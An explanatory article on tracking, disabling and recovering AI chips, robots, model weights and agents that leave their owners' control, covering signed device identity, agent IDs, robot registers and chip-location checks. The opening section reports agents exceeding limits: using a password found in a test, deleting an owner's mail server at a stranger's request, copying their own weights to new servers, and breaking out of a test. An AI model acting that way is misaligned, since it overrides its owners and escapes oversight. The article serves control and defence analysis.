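# Tracking, disabling and recovering AI systems that leave their owners' control

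## What it means for an AI system to leave its owner's control

An AI system leaves its owner's control when the person or body legally entitled to direct it can no longer do so. This can happen to four kinds of system: AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models; robots and vehicles that a model steers; model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model; and agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can run code, send messages or use accounts. An owner can lose control of any of these when someone takes the system, when it acts outside its limits, or when it passes somewhere the owner's authority does not reach.

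Chips leave their owners' control mostly because people move them, since a chip does only what its software tells it to do. For example, a trader buys a server for a data centre in one country, then ships it to another where export law bars the sale. A robot can leave through its own actions, as when a warehouse machine drives out through the gate after its operator has told it to halt. If someone takes that machine across a border, it may work perfectly and in plain view while the people using it ignore its owner's court order. With model weights, the usual worry is that an employee or intruder will copy the file. With agents, the usual worry is the agent's own actions, such as finding a password during a test and using it to reach a computer outside the test.

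These routes overlap (stolen weights can power an agent that then misbehaves), but the route affects what an owner can do next. A thief has reason to disguise a stolen system. A misbehaving agent often still has its owner's passwords and runs on computers the owner pays for, which makes it easier to find and stop. If a machine is abroad, the owner may already know where it is, and then the only difficulty is legal.

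### Weights, agents, credentials and signatures

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the strengths of the connections in a large network of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, explains that these strengths are called weights. The finished list of weights is the model. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot's published description of its model of that name, gives a total of 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, that is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Running the model is harder because the computer has to hold the weights in fast memory, which takes a group of AI chips for a model of this size. Developers also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so an owner usually has several versions to guard.

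A model's weights do nothing until a program runs them, and the difference between model and program matters a good deal for stopping an AI system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model only produces text requesting that the email be sent, and the program that holds the email account sends it. In the same way, if a model produces text that would resist its shutdown if carried out, nothing happens until the program acts on it. The program is ordinary software, so whatever the model writes, someone can stop the program by ordinary measures such as closing its account or cutting its connection.

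That view of an agent is helpful, but it assumes that whoever wants to stop the program controls it. The assumption fails if the agent has obtained other people's passwords or started a second copy of its program on a remote machine. Perez acknowledges this elsewhere in the study, noting that stopping the activity at one point may leave it running at another.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program use a service. In the simplest case, the service checks little besides the credential, so it cannot distinguish the owner's agent from a thief who holds the same token. A copy works as well as the original. The service can revoke a credential, which makes every copy useless, though not always immediately, because some tokens stay valid until a built-in expiry time. Revoking one credential does not affect any others the agent may hold.

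A cryptographic signature is safer than a password because the signer never has to reveal the secret. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that is kept secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message, the signer runs a calculation on the message and the private key, which produces a short string called the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

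To check a distant chip, a server sends it a random number, which the chip signs and returns. The number is new each time, so a recording of an old reply will not pass. Location checks build on this exchange by timing the reply. Attestation also builds on it, by having a device sign a statement of which device it is and what software it runs. A device can also check signatures from its maker. If it stores the maker's public key, it can be designed to stop working until it receives a new permission signed by the maker, which is called an operating licence.

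A signature proves only that somebody with the private key signed the message. If a thief copies the key, the thief's signatures can't be told apart from the owner's, so chip makers try to store keys in hardware that prevents copying.

### Who can stop it

A law firm might use an agent to handle its correspondence. One company trained the model and owns its weights, a second built the agent and sells it as a service, and a third, a cloud provider, runs the program on its machines. A clerk at the firm types the instructions. If the agent starts writing to the wrong people, the clerk can tell it to stop, which works if the agent complies. The firm can withdraw the agent's passwords, the vendor can end the program, the cloud provider can switch off the machine it runs on, and the model's maker can refuse to answer the agent's requests. Each of these measures stops something different, and the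 firm does not control the most effective one, even though the letters go out in its name.

Four roles need to be distinguished. The owner has the legal right to control the system, the maker built it, the user gives it work, and the host runs the computers on which the model or agent executes. One company can fill several roles, and a role is often split among several companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain from the developer of a model, through one or more businesses that adapt it, usually on cloud infrastructure, to the user, and concludes that no single entity controls the whole chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act instead distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. The same article warns that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto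 end users, who are then held responsible for things they cannot practically control.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes more sharply between an agent's mandate and its ownership. The mandate is the authority to act for someone. A customer can revoke it, but the program may keep running, because shutting it down is up to the vendor that operates it. The paper uses "owner" for whoever keeps the agent running and can stop it. That usage is awkward when a system has been lost or stolen. A company whose weights are on a thief's server still owns them in law but can't shut the system down, while the thief can. If the thief rents the server, the cloud provider can also shut the system down, but quite possibly doesn't know what is running there.

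How much control the maker has depends on the product. A robot maker that signs its machines' software updates may be able to disable a robot that the buyer cannot find. A model maker has the most control when it keeps the weights to itself and runs the model for its customers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic could detect and ban accounts that misused its Claude models because the models run on a system the company oversees, but that models people run on their own hardware have no such oversight.

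Perez provides some evidence on how often stops fail to happen, based on about 1,400 reports of AI harm that two language models from rival laboratories coded independently. Roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept in the analysis involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing depended on the system. For harms through information or money, some practical means of intervening usually existed, but nobody had clear authority to use it. For physical machines and agents, the means themselves were mostly missing. The 80% probably overstates how rare stops are, because a database of harms tends to overlook cases that a working stop ended early. The split between missing authority and missing means is the more useful finding, because a new law can grant authority but can't provide the means until engineers have built them.

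Someone with no right to stop an AI system can also gain the power to do so. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone else asked it to. Perez cites another case from the same study, in which an agent shut itself down and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's.

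### Tracking, disabling and recovering

An owner who has lost control of an AI system faces three tasks. Tracking means identifying the system and locating it. Disabling means making it unable to work, either by remote command or through action by whoever hosts it. Recovering means bringing it back under the owner's control or, where copies exist, making sure that nobody else has a usable copy.

Tracking usually has to come before disabling or recovery. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list chip location first among their technical measures, arguing that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. But revoking a credential doesn't require knowing where the agent is, and a chip that needs a current operating licence will stop wherever it is if nobody renews the licence. These tasks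 can also interfere with each other. A robot that has lost all power no longer reports its position, and a host that wipes a server to kill an agent may wipe the only record of where else the agent had been.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals with catastrophes, but its distinction between containing a system and removing the threat also applies to small cases. These are separate steps, and relaxing containment before the threat is removed recreates the original problem. An owner makes this mistake by restoring an agent's credentials while a dormant second copy remains on another machine.

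Recovery achieves more when the lost item can't be copied. Police who seize a missing chip or robot end the loss, except for any data already copied from it. A model's weights can be copied without removing the original, so the owner may not notice the theft. Seizing the thief's drive only returns a file the owner still has, and it doesn't show how many other copies exist.

The *International AI Safety Report* notes that model weights can't be recalled wholesale once developers have deliberately released them. Sites that host models for download, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take a model down, which deters casual users but doesn't affect copies that people have already stored or uploaded elsewhere. Stolen weights would pose much the same problem. The Report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a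 thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place, so a theft could go unnoticed.

Credentials can be copied too, but they only work when a service accepts them, so the service can cancel every copy at once. Weights need no such approval, but running them takes chips, which are physical objects in particular places and can't be copied like files. Barnett and colleagues therefore treat chips as the main point of intervention, and expect that preventing the use of powerful weights becomes very hard once they are public or in malicious hands.

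Agents fall in between. A host can end an agent's process on the computers it runs, but another instance can run elsewhere if someone, or the agent itself, has copied the weights and the program. The Report mentions a laboratory study in which researchers presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers when given the opportunity. An agent that only calls a model over the internet is easier to stop, since the company serving the model can cut it off.

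### How serious a loss

In AI policy, "loss of control" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. The *International AI Safety Report* uses it only for cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems come to "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition's wording, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), was "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording also covers cases where there is a clear path but following it would be extremely costly.

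Most of the losses that trouble an owner are milder, for two reasons. A thief who has the weights controls them, so they are not outside *anyone's* control. And an agent running out of control on a rented server stops when the host turns the server off, which costs very little. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. One party can therefore lose control while another has it, as with the stolen weights. A party can also lose control at one level and keep it at another, as when a courier firm loses a robot but still delivers its parcels.

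Some definitions set a lower threshold. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites a US Senate bill whose definition covers any system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. Almost every case of an agent exceeding its limits would meet that definition, and Stix and colleagues worry that officials would raise false alarms. They propose three degrees instead. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and has the most severe consequences possible, such as human extinction. They based these categories on twelve scenarios from the literature, which they rated for severity and persistence using economic impact as a proxy, and they acknowledge that the boundaries are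 inexact.

A missing server or a stray robot is at most a deviation. Stolen weights could be worse if the model is good at something dangerous, because copying makes the loss persist. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers described the July 2026 breakout of agents from an OpenAI test as the first real-world loss of control. But Hugging Face, the company under attack, stopped the agents before it knew whose they were, so the episode falls short of the Report's definition.

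The degree of loss of control depends on how well people have prepared as well as on what the system does. Gruetzemacher argues that preparation, such as giving power plants physical shutdown controls that only people can operate, can turn a scenario from one that is impossible to recover from into one that is very costly. Conversely, an agent that its host could shut down in a minute presumably becomes expensive to stop if nobody can work out who the host is.

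## Proving which machine or agent this is and who answers for it

Before an owner can get a robot back or have an agent shut down, someone has to show that it is the missing one and work out who is responsible for it. This requires an identifier (a name or number belonging to a single system), a record linking the identifier to a person or company, and a way to check that the system presenting the identifier is the one it belongs to. A private key inside a chip makes that check possible because the chip can sign messages with it, whereas anyone can print a serial number on a casing.

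### How a device proves which device it is

The maker gives the machine its identity at the factory. A security chip on the machine's main circuit board generates a private key and is designed never to release it. The maker then signs a short file, called a certificate, containing the machine's serial number and the matching public key. The machine stores the certificate, and the seller records who bought the machine.

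When the machine later connects to a server, it presents the certificate. The server checks the maker's signature to confirm which public key goes with that serial number. Certificates aren't secret, so a thief could have copied this one from another machine. To rule that out, the server also sends a random number, which the machine can sign correctly only if it has the matching private key, and checks the signed reply against the public key in the certificate.

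Attestation adds evidence about software. As the machine starts up, each program computes a short digest of the next program before running it, and the security chip stores the digests. The chip signs them together with the server's random number, and the server compares them with the digests of software the maker has approved. A match shows that the machine started with approved software, but not that the software is free of flaws or that nobody has interfered with it since.

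The maker can withdraw a machine's identity by adding its certificate to a revocation list, or by issuing certificates that last only a few days and then not renewing them. A server that never checks the list will keep accepting a revoked certificate until it expires. Both methods leave the key in the chip, so a stolen machine can still prove which machine it is. If the maker has marked it as stolen instead of deleting its record, the maker can alert the owner when the machine next connects.

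The key contains no information about ownership, though. If the buyer resells the machine and nobody updates the seller's record, the check will still identify the machine but will lead to the original buyer instead of the current owner.

### Drones

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Remote ID rule requires most drones to broadcast their identity in flight, so that a police officer on the ground, for example, can identify one overhead. The drone transmits an identifier, its position, altitude and speed, and the position of the pilot's control station. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the message, but the owner's name stays in the FAA's registration records. The European Union's counterpart, which has applied to many drones since January 2024, adds the operator's registration number, so the broadcast identifies the responsible operator as well as the aircraft.

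In the United States, much of the trouble has been in receiving and using the broadcasts. *Drones* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the police agencies GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID. GAO added that local police may lack the equipment to read a drone's broadcast. The FAA was building an interface to give police the registration data, but MeriTalk quotes GAO as finding that the FAA had no plan or timeline for releasing the interface.

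The broadcasts, which use Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, also have limited range. Drone companies told GAO that these don't provide real-time, networked data on a drone's location, according to Unmanned Airspace's *GAO calls for action to improve drone identification in the national airspace*. The owner of a stolen drone therefore needs someone with a receiver near the drone to pick up its broadcast.

It is hard to tell from enforcement records how many pilots comply. The FAA (2026) reported fines for 18 operations with violations between 2023 and 2025, but the examples it gave were flights near emergency aircraft, over crowds or in restricted airspace, not missing broadcasts. Warwick's *Study Highlights Drone Remote ID Limitations* reports that an FAA research centre found limitations in remote identification when it analysed drone activity.

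A Remote ID broadcast is also weaker evidence than a signed reply. The US rule requires tamper-resistant equipment but not a signature on each message, so a receiver can't distinguish a drone's real identifier from a copy sent by another transmitter. The system works best on pilots who mean to be identifiable. If police notice a drone that broadcasts nothing, they at least have a reason to look for its pilot.

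### Humanoid robots

China appears to be the first country with a national register of humanoid robots. A standards committee backed by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched the registration platform on 22 May 2026, according to Trivium China's *Humanoid robots get ID cards* (2026). Each robot receives a 29-character code. According to Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots*, two characters identify the country, four the manufacturer, six the model and seventeen the individual machine.

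The accompanying standard covers the robot's whole life. Zhou (2026) reports in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, that the code must be unique and unalterable, and that every humanoid robot sold or used in China must have an entry in a product information system. Repairers need authorisation to replace a key part, and must then link the code to the robot again and retest the robot. By June the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies. Antena 3's *China va elibera în premieră cărți de identitate pentru roboții umanoizi* describes a rule of "no code, no market access" and a ban on refurbishing and reselling scrapped robots. The ban makes it harder to pass off a stolen robot as a rebuilt one.

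It is less clear how much of this someone on the street could use. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) describes a passer-by scanning a robot's "ID card" with a phone to see its maker, model and production date. A week later, the Beijing municipal government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) still described the cards as a future feature. A code that a phone reads off a casing is a printed serial number linked to a database, so if someone copies it onto a second robot, the scan will bring up the first robot's record.

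### Agents

An agent has no casing to label, and it usually shares its computer with other programs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. Identifying only the model would not be specific enough, because two sessions with the same model can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID would include an identifier for the system and the instance, along with "attributes", which are any information that might help someone dealing with the agent.

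The company that runs the agent, which the paper calls the deployer, would issue and sign the ID when a user starts a new session. The agent would then send the ID with each request to an outside service, which would check it. If the agent malfunctioned and started flooding discussion forums with spam, each forum could block the ID and report it to the deployer, which would see several complaints about the same agent and could shut it down. Access tokens don't allow this, because they don't identify an agent across different services. However, Chan and colleagues admit that a deployer could ignore the complaints.

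They consider three attacks. Someone could alter an ID on its way to the service, which ordinary encryption of web traffic prevents. Someone could forge an ID, which the service could detect if deployers signed their IDs. Or someone could attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Preventing that requires cryptographically linking the ID to the messages the agent sends. Even with these protections, the service has to trust the deployer to fill in the ID correctly. Chan and colleagues noted in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's published documentation, so even an ID filled in honestly could have pointed to out-of-date information.

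Chan and others tentatively suggest that an ID's attributes include the system's documentation, a database of incidents involving it, and links from each instance to any that created it or that it created. The links would help when, for example, an agent making scam calls has started helper agents at several companies. But a user can easily break them by pasting an old conversation into a new session. A follow-up paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), discusses separate channels for agent traffic, where services could require an ID. It leaves open when an ID should link to the user, and whether someone who has an agent's identifier should be able to contact the agent.

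None of the three suggested attributes identifies anyone who answers for the agent. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype register of AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, which does include the human operator, along with the base model and its version. For an agent that has left its owner's control, the most urgent entry would be a contact who can stop it, who may be the vendor or the host rather than the user. A useful ID would therefore record the operator, the host, the model version, the agent that started this one, and an expiry date.

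An ID can also cover the agent's code. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that a key alone proves neither who is operating an agent nor that its program is unchanged, and describes a prototype that ties the identity to both. The industry group Coalition for Secure AI (2026) recommends short-lived identities tied to a signature of the agent's current code and model, with a new check at every critical operation. An altered agent would then fail the check. So would an agent that its owner had legitimately updated, until someone issued it a new identity. (Recognising a model whose weights someone has altered is a separate problem.)

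### Standards for agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting existing login standards to agents. NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends standards including OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give an agent a token with limited permissions instead of a password, and SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on Web Bot Auth for the open web. An automated visitor signs its requests, and the website checks the signature against a public key that the visitor's operator has published.

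In October 2026 NIST published ten design principles. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, an agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, and it has not yet published its practical guide.

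This work will help owners manage agents they already control, but it covers strangers' agents in much less depth. The project's concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), expressly leaves agents from untrusted outside sources to later work, although those are the agents a victim would most need to identify. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) makes a similar complaint about NIST's guidance on rogue agents. The gap is real, although Parnes is an executive at a security company and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

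### Altered, cloned and borrowed identities

A new casing or printed number disguises a machine from people and cameras but doesn't change its device key. Rewriting the serial number in its software doesn't help much if the server checks the machine's certificate, because the maker's signature covers the original number and the new one won't match.

Swapped parts are harder to deal with because the key identifies the circuit board that carries the security chip, not the whole machine. If a thief replaces the board, the stolen robot takes on the new board's identity. If someone moves the stolen board into another robot, the check flags a machine that is otherwise legitimate. Comparing the other parts with a factory list can identify both kinds of swap, but only if repairers keep the list up to date. At a test production line in Beijing, each of a robot's more than 1,000 parts has its own identity,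 according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

A cloned identity means that two machines present the same identifier. If the clone has copied only the number, it can't sign a reply correctly, so a signature check exposes it. Where there is no signature to check, as with drone broadcasts and printed codes, people checking a register can at best see that the same number is in two places at once. They can't tell from this which machine is genuine, and the police may stop the lawful owner. If someone copies the private key too, both machines pass every signature check, and revoking the certificate disables the genuine machine's identity along with the clone's.

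Agents can avoid identity checks by using a person's account. NIST's blog post describes people giving agents their own passwords as a common pattern, and warns that businesses may then struggle to tell the agent from the human. The service's records show the person's name, and checks on agent IDs don't catch the agent because it never presents one. A partial remedy is to tie each access token to a private key. This stops a thief who has only the token, but may not stop an agent running on the user's own computer, which may be able to use the key too. The remaining evidence is the host's records of which programs ran, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed how hard it can be to trace an intruder from the victim's side.

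People can also lend agent IDs. Chan and colleagues expect people to be somewhat reluctant to do this, because the borrower could ruin the ID's reputation, but they doubt that anyone could prevent lending altogether.

### A robot with a new shell and a new number

Suppose an inspection robot disappears from a factory. Months later, a dealer offers a robot with a different shell and a new serial number on its label and in its settings menu. It contains the missing robot's circuit board, with the original device key.

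A careful buyer looks up the new number. If the thief made it up, the register has no record of it, and under China's rule the dealer couldn't lawfully sell the robot. If the thief copied it from another robot of the same model, the buyer sees a valid record with the right maker and model and has no reason to be suspicious.

The buyer then connects the robot to the maker's server for a software update. The robot presents its certificate, which contains the old serial number, and signs the server's random number. The server finds that the serial number in the certificate doesn't match the one in the settings, and that the factory has reported the old number as stolen. The maker can now tell the factory that its circuit board is online.

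That is strong evidence, but a repair shop might have bought the board as a spare part without knowing where it came from. So the maker also checks the serial numbers of the motors and sensors against the factory list. If nearly all match, this is the missing robot in a new shell. If only the board matches, the rest of the missing robot is somewhere else. Neither result settles who now owns the robot or the board, since the buyer may have paid for it in good faith.

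The check also depends on the robot contacting the maker. If the buyer never connects the robot, the key inside can still identify it, but nobody checks the key.

### Making alteration an offence

There are few honest reasons to change a vehicle's identification number, so legislators have made the change itself a crime. Under US federal law, knowingly altering or removing the number of a motor vehicle or vehicle part carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove who stole the car. The law exempts repairers who reasonably need to remove a number to do their work. Britain's Mobile Telephones (Re-programming) Act 2002 makes it an offence, also punishable by up to five years in prison, to change the number that identifies a handset to a network. It exempts the manufacturer and anyone acting with the manufacturer's written consent.

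The factory's robot probably falls outside both laws, though the British one might cover a mobile modem inside it. China's standard requires robot codes to be unalterable, but a standards committee can't make altering them a crime. A legislature extending the vehicle offence to robots would need to exempt honest repairs, and could reasonably model the exemption on China's rule that repairers need authorisation to replace key parts.

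For agents, the nearest equivalent is using someone else's credentials, which computer-misuse laws often already punish. Those laws generally require a person who intended the access, and there may be no such person if the agent found the password by itself. Civil liability is also unsettled. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate.

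### Why phone blocklists fail abroad

Stolen phones show the limits of an identity check that depends on a national list. A handset reports a 15-digit number, its IMEI, when it joins a mobile network. After a theft, the owner's network operator can add the IMEI to a blocklist that it shares with the country's other operators, and they refuse to connect the phone. A thief can get around the list by rewriting the number, because the network doesn't verify it, or more simply by selling the phone in a country whose operators don't check the list.

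The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, runs an international list of stolen phones, but it can't make every operator use it. An operator that turns away a stolen phone loses a customer and mostly benefits phone owners in another country. The account locks that phone makers build into handsets can work abroad, because the phone contacts the same company wherever someone tries to set it up.

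A national robot register would have the same weakness. Antena 3 reports that China's code is meant to provide a technical basis for recognition by other countries, but foreign authorities would have to agree to check it. A check run by the maker doesn't need their agreement, but the owner needs the maker's help and may not get it if the government of the maker's country objects.

### Privacy

Identity systems also make it easier to track people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details of an agent's activities could reveal who its user is, and that hackers or an overreaching government could obtain the deployer's records. Companies could recognise an agent from one website to the next, as they do people with cookies. Biometric Update's article on China's robot IDs cites a claim that monitoring covers maintenance logs, what a robot is used for and live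 data on its condition. If the robot were in a private home, this data would reveal a good deal about the household.

US drone pilots argued in court that the Remote ID rule amounted to constant warrantless surveillance. In *RaceDayQuads v. FAA* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld the rule, reasoning that people who fly drones in the open air can't ordinarily expect their location to be private. The court left room for challenges to particular uses of the data. Its reasoning is harder to apply to AI agents, which often handle their users' private correspondence.

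The usual reply is that an ID doesn't have to include a name. A service might see only that a certified company is responsible for an agent, while the deployer keeps the record of who the user is. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes doing this with zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods of proving that a statement is true, such as that an agent has a valid certification, without revealing anything else.

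Such methods protect users from the service that receives the ID, but not from whoever keeps the record linking the ID to a person. Without that record, nobody could find out who answers for the agent, so the real dispute is over who should keep it and what should be required to open it. Requiring a court order would answer much of the objection in countries with independent courts, but little of it elsewhere.

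Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now, mainly in settings such as large financial transactions and contacting people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps more slowly. That seems a sensible compromise for ordinary agents, but it also lets an agent that has escaped its owner use services without an ID, at worst more slowly.

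## Checking where AI chips are after they are sold

A device key identifies the chip responding to a server but doesn't show where the chip is. Location matters because US export controls forbid sending advanced AI chips on to China without a licence. The buyer owns the chip and often moves it, so the people looking for a missing chip are usually US officials or the maker's compliance staff, who can't count on the owner's help.

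### The scale of chip smuggling

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. This is the median from a model that extrapolates from known cases, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about a tenth of the AI training computing power that China acquired that year.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's AI computing power. For 2024 alone, Epoch estimates 169,000 chips, fairly close to the CNAS figure. Epoch borrowed part of its model from CNAS, so the similarity is weaker confirmation than it would be if the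 estimates were independent.

The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed that journalists and investigators had found about a quarter of all smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

Two cases account for roughly nine-tenths of the 282,000 or so H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of known diversions. One concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, although Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China or somewhere Nvidia didn't look. The low end of Epoch's estimate for the number diverted in this case is zero.

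The other is the Super Micro case, which US prosecutors announced in March 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a co-founder of the server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The company had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including about $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working dummy servers for the manufacturer's own auditors, and later put serial-number stickers on some of them for a US Commerce Department inspection.

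These allegations are unproven, and the co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). But they show why counting boxes and labels gives only weak evidence that the chips are still there.

Other prosecutions are similar but smaller in scale. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand.

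### How a reply time limits the distance

A delay check uses a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number to sign and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the time puts an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. In a millisecond, light covers about 300 km in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows a distance of at most 150 km at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 100 km through fibre.

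Suppose a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds. The chip is within 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre, or within 1,500 km if some of the route might have been faster, such as a radio link. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre and 17 at the speed of light in a vacuum.

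A chip known to be within 1,000 km of Singapore could still be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. A check like this can show that a chip has stayed out of China, but it wouldn't be enough on its own to find a missing one.

The signature matters as much as the timing, because without it any computer in Singapore could send a quick reply. The chip takes some time to compute the signature, and the server can't distinguish this from travel time. This delay can only make the chip look farther away than it is.

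A slow reply doesn't show how far away the chip is. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 km away by fibre, so it could be in Shenzhen or in the building next to the server. The network may have sent the signal by a roundabout route, or the operator may have delayed it on purpose. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls reply time one-sided evidence because an operator can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light.

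Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, suggests that deliberately delaying a chip's replies could still expose a smuggler, because the delay would leave a suspiciously wide range of possible locations. That seems a good reason to send an inspector, although a congested network can produce the same result. A change in reply time is more informative than a single slow reply. If a chip has answered in 3 milliseconds for a year and then starts taking 40, something about the chip or its connection has changed.

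Several servers can locate a chip more precisely than one, because the chip must be where all their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that extra accuracy is most valuable for chips near the border of a country under export controls. If a data centre is 60 km from such a border, even a server next door must receive the chip's reply within 0.6 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is across the border, or within 0.4 milliseconds on the stricter assumption.

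### Tests on real chips

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that a delay check worked on H100s in a demonstration that used rented Google cloud machines as the landmark servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the H100 prototype as rudimentary. It also says that Nvidia is developing its own version, which will time replies to Nvidia's own servers and will reportedly start with its newer Blackwell chips.

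Alpay and Alpay rented machines containing GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip) and used network timings to check each machine's advertised location. For a machine advertised as being in Sofia, they measured reply times to 30 fixed points around the world. Each reply time limits how far the machine can be from that point, and the tightest limit was 3,168 km. This ruled out New York and Singapore but not Reykjavik.

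The results improved greatly when Alpay and Alpay used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. For a machine with a Blackwell B200, 168 devices gave usable timings, and the nearest got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which means it was at most 79 km from the machine. The timings placed the machine within 44 km of its advertised data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. Accuracy depends mostly on how close the measuring devices are. The timings placed an older V100 only within 270 km of its advertised site, because the nearest usable device was much farther away.

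Alpay and Alpay had to discard one more device from the B200 test. It recorded a reply in under a millisecond, which is physically impossible at the distance implied by its registered position, so that position was presumably wrong. The error was obvious because there were 168 other devices to compare it with. A government relying on one or two landmarks would have to be very sure of the landmarks' positions.

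These tests show how well timing can locate a cooperative machine, but they timed the machine's network connection, not a signed reply from the chip. To identify the chip, Alpay and Alpay separately measured small differences in how fast its parts reach memory. The pattern stayed stable through six hours of heavy use and distinguished two Blackwell chips without error, but the two were different products. Telling apart two chips of the same model is harder, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that.

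### Satellites, hidden trackers and inspections

Satellite positioning is another way to locate a chip, but Mulligan points out that its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. Forged signals can also make a receiver calculate the wrong location. A delay check avoids the first problem by using the network connection the chip already has.

Delay checks can't locate chips in transit, because a chip in a crate has no power or network connection and can't respond. Avellar and Grunewald note that nobody would detect a diversion during this period. Hidden trackers can be used to follow shipments instead. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to be diverted to China. Some were in the packaging and others inside the servers.

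A tracker's usefulness depends on where it is placed. In the scheme that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, a tracker in the original box would have stayed in Southeast Asia when the servers were repacked, while one inside a server would have gone on to China. Even a tracker inside a server cannot locate a chip that someone has removed from it. Trackers also need power and a signal, and smugglers who expect them can look for them. They therefore suit investigations of particular shipments better than routine monitoring of every chip.

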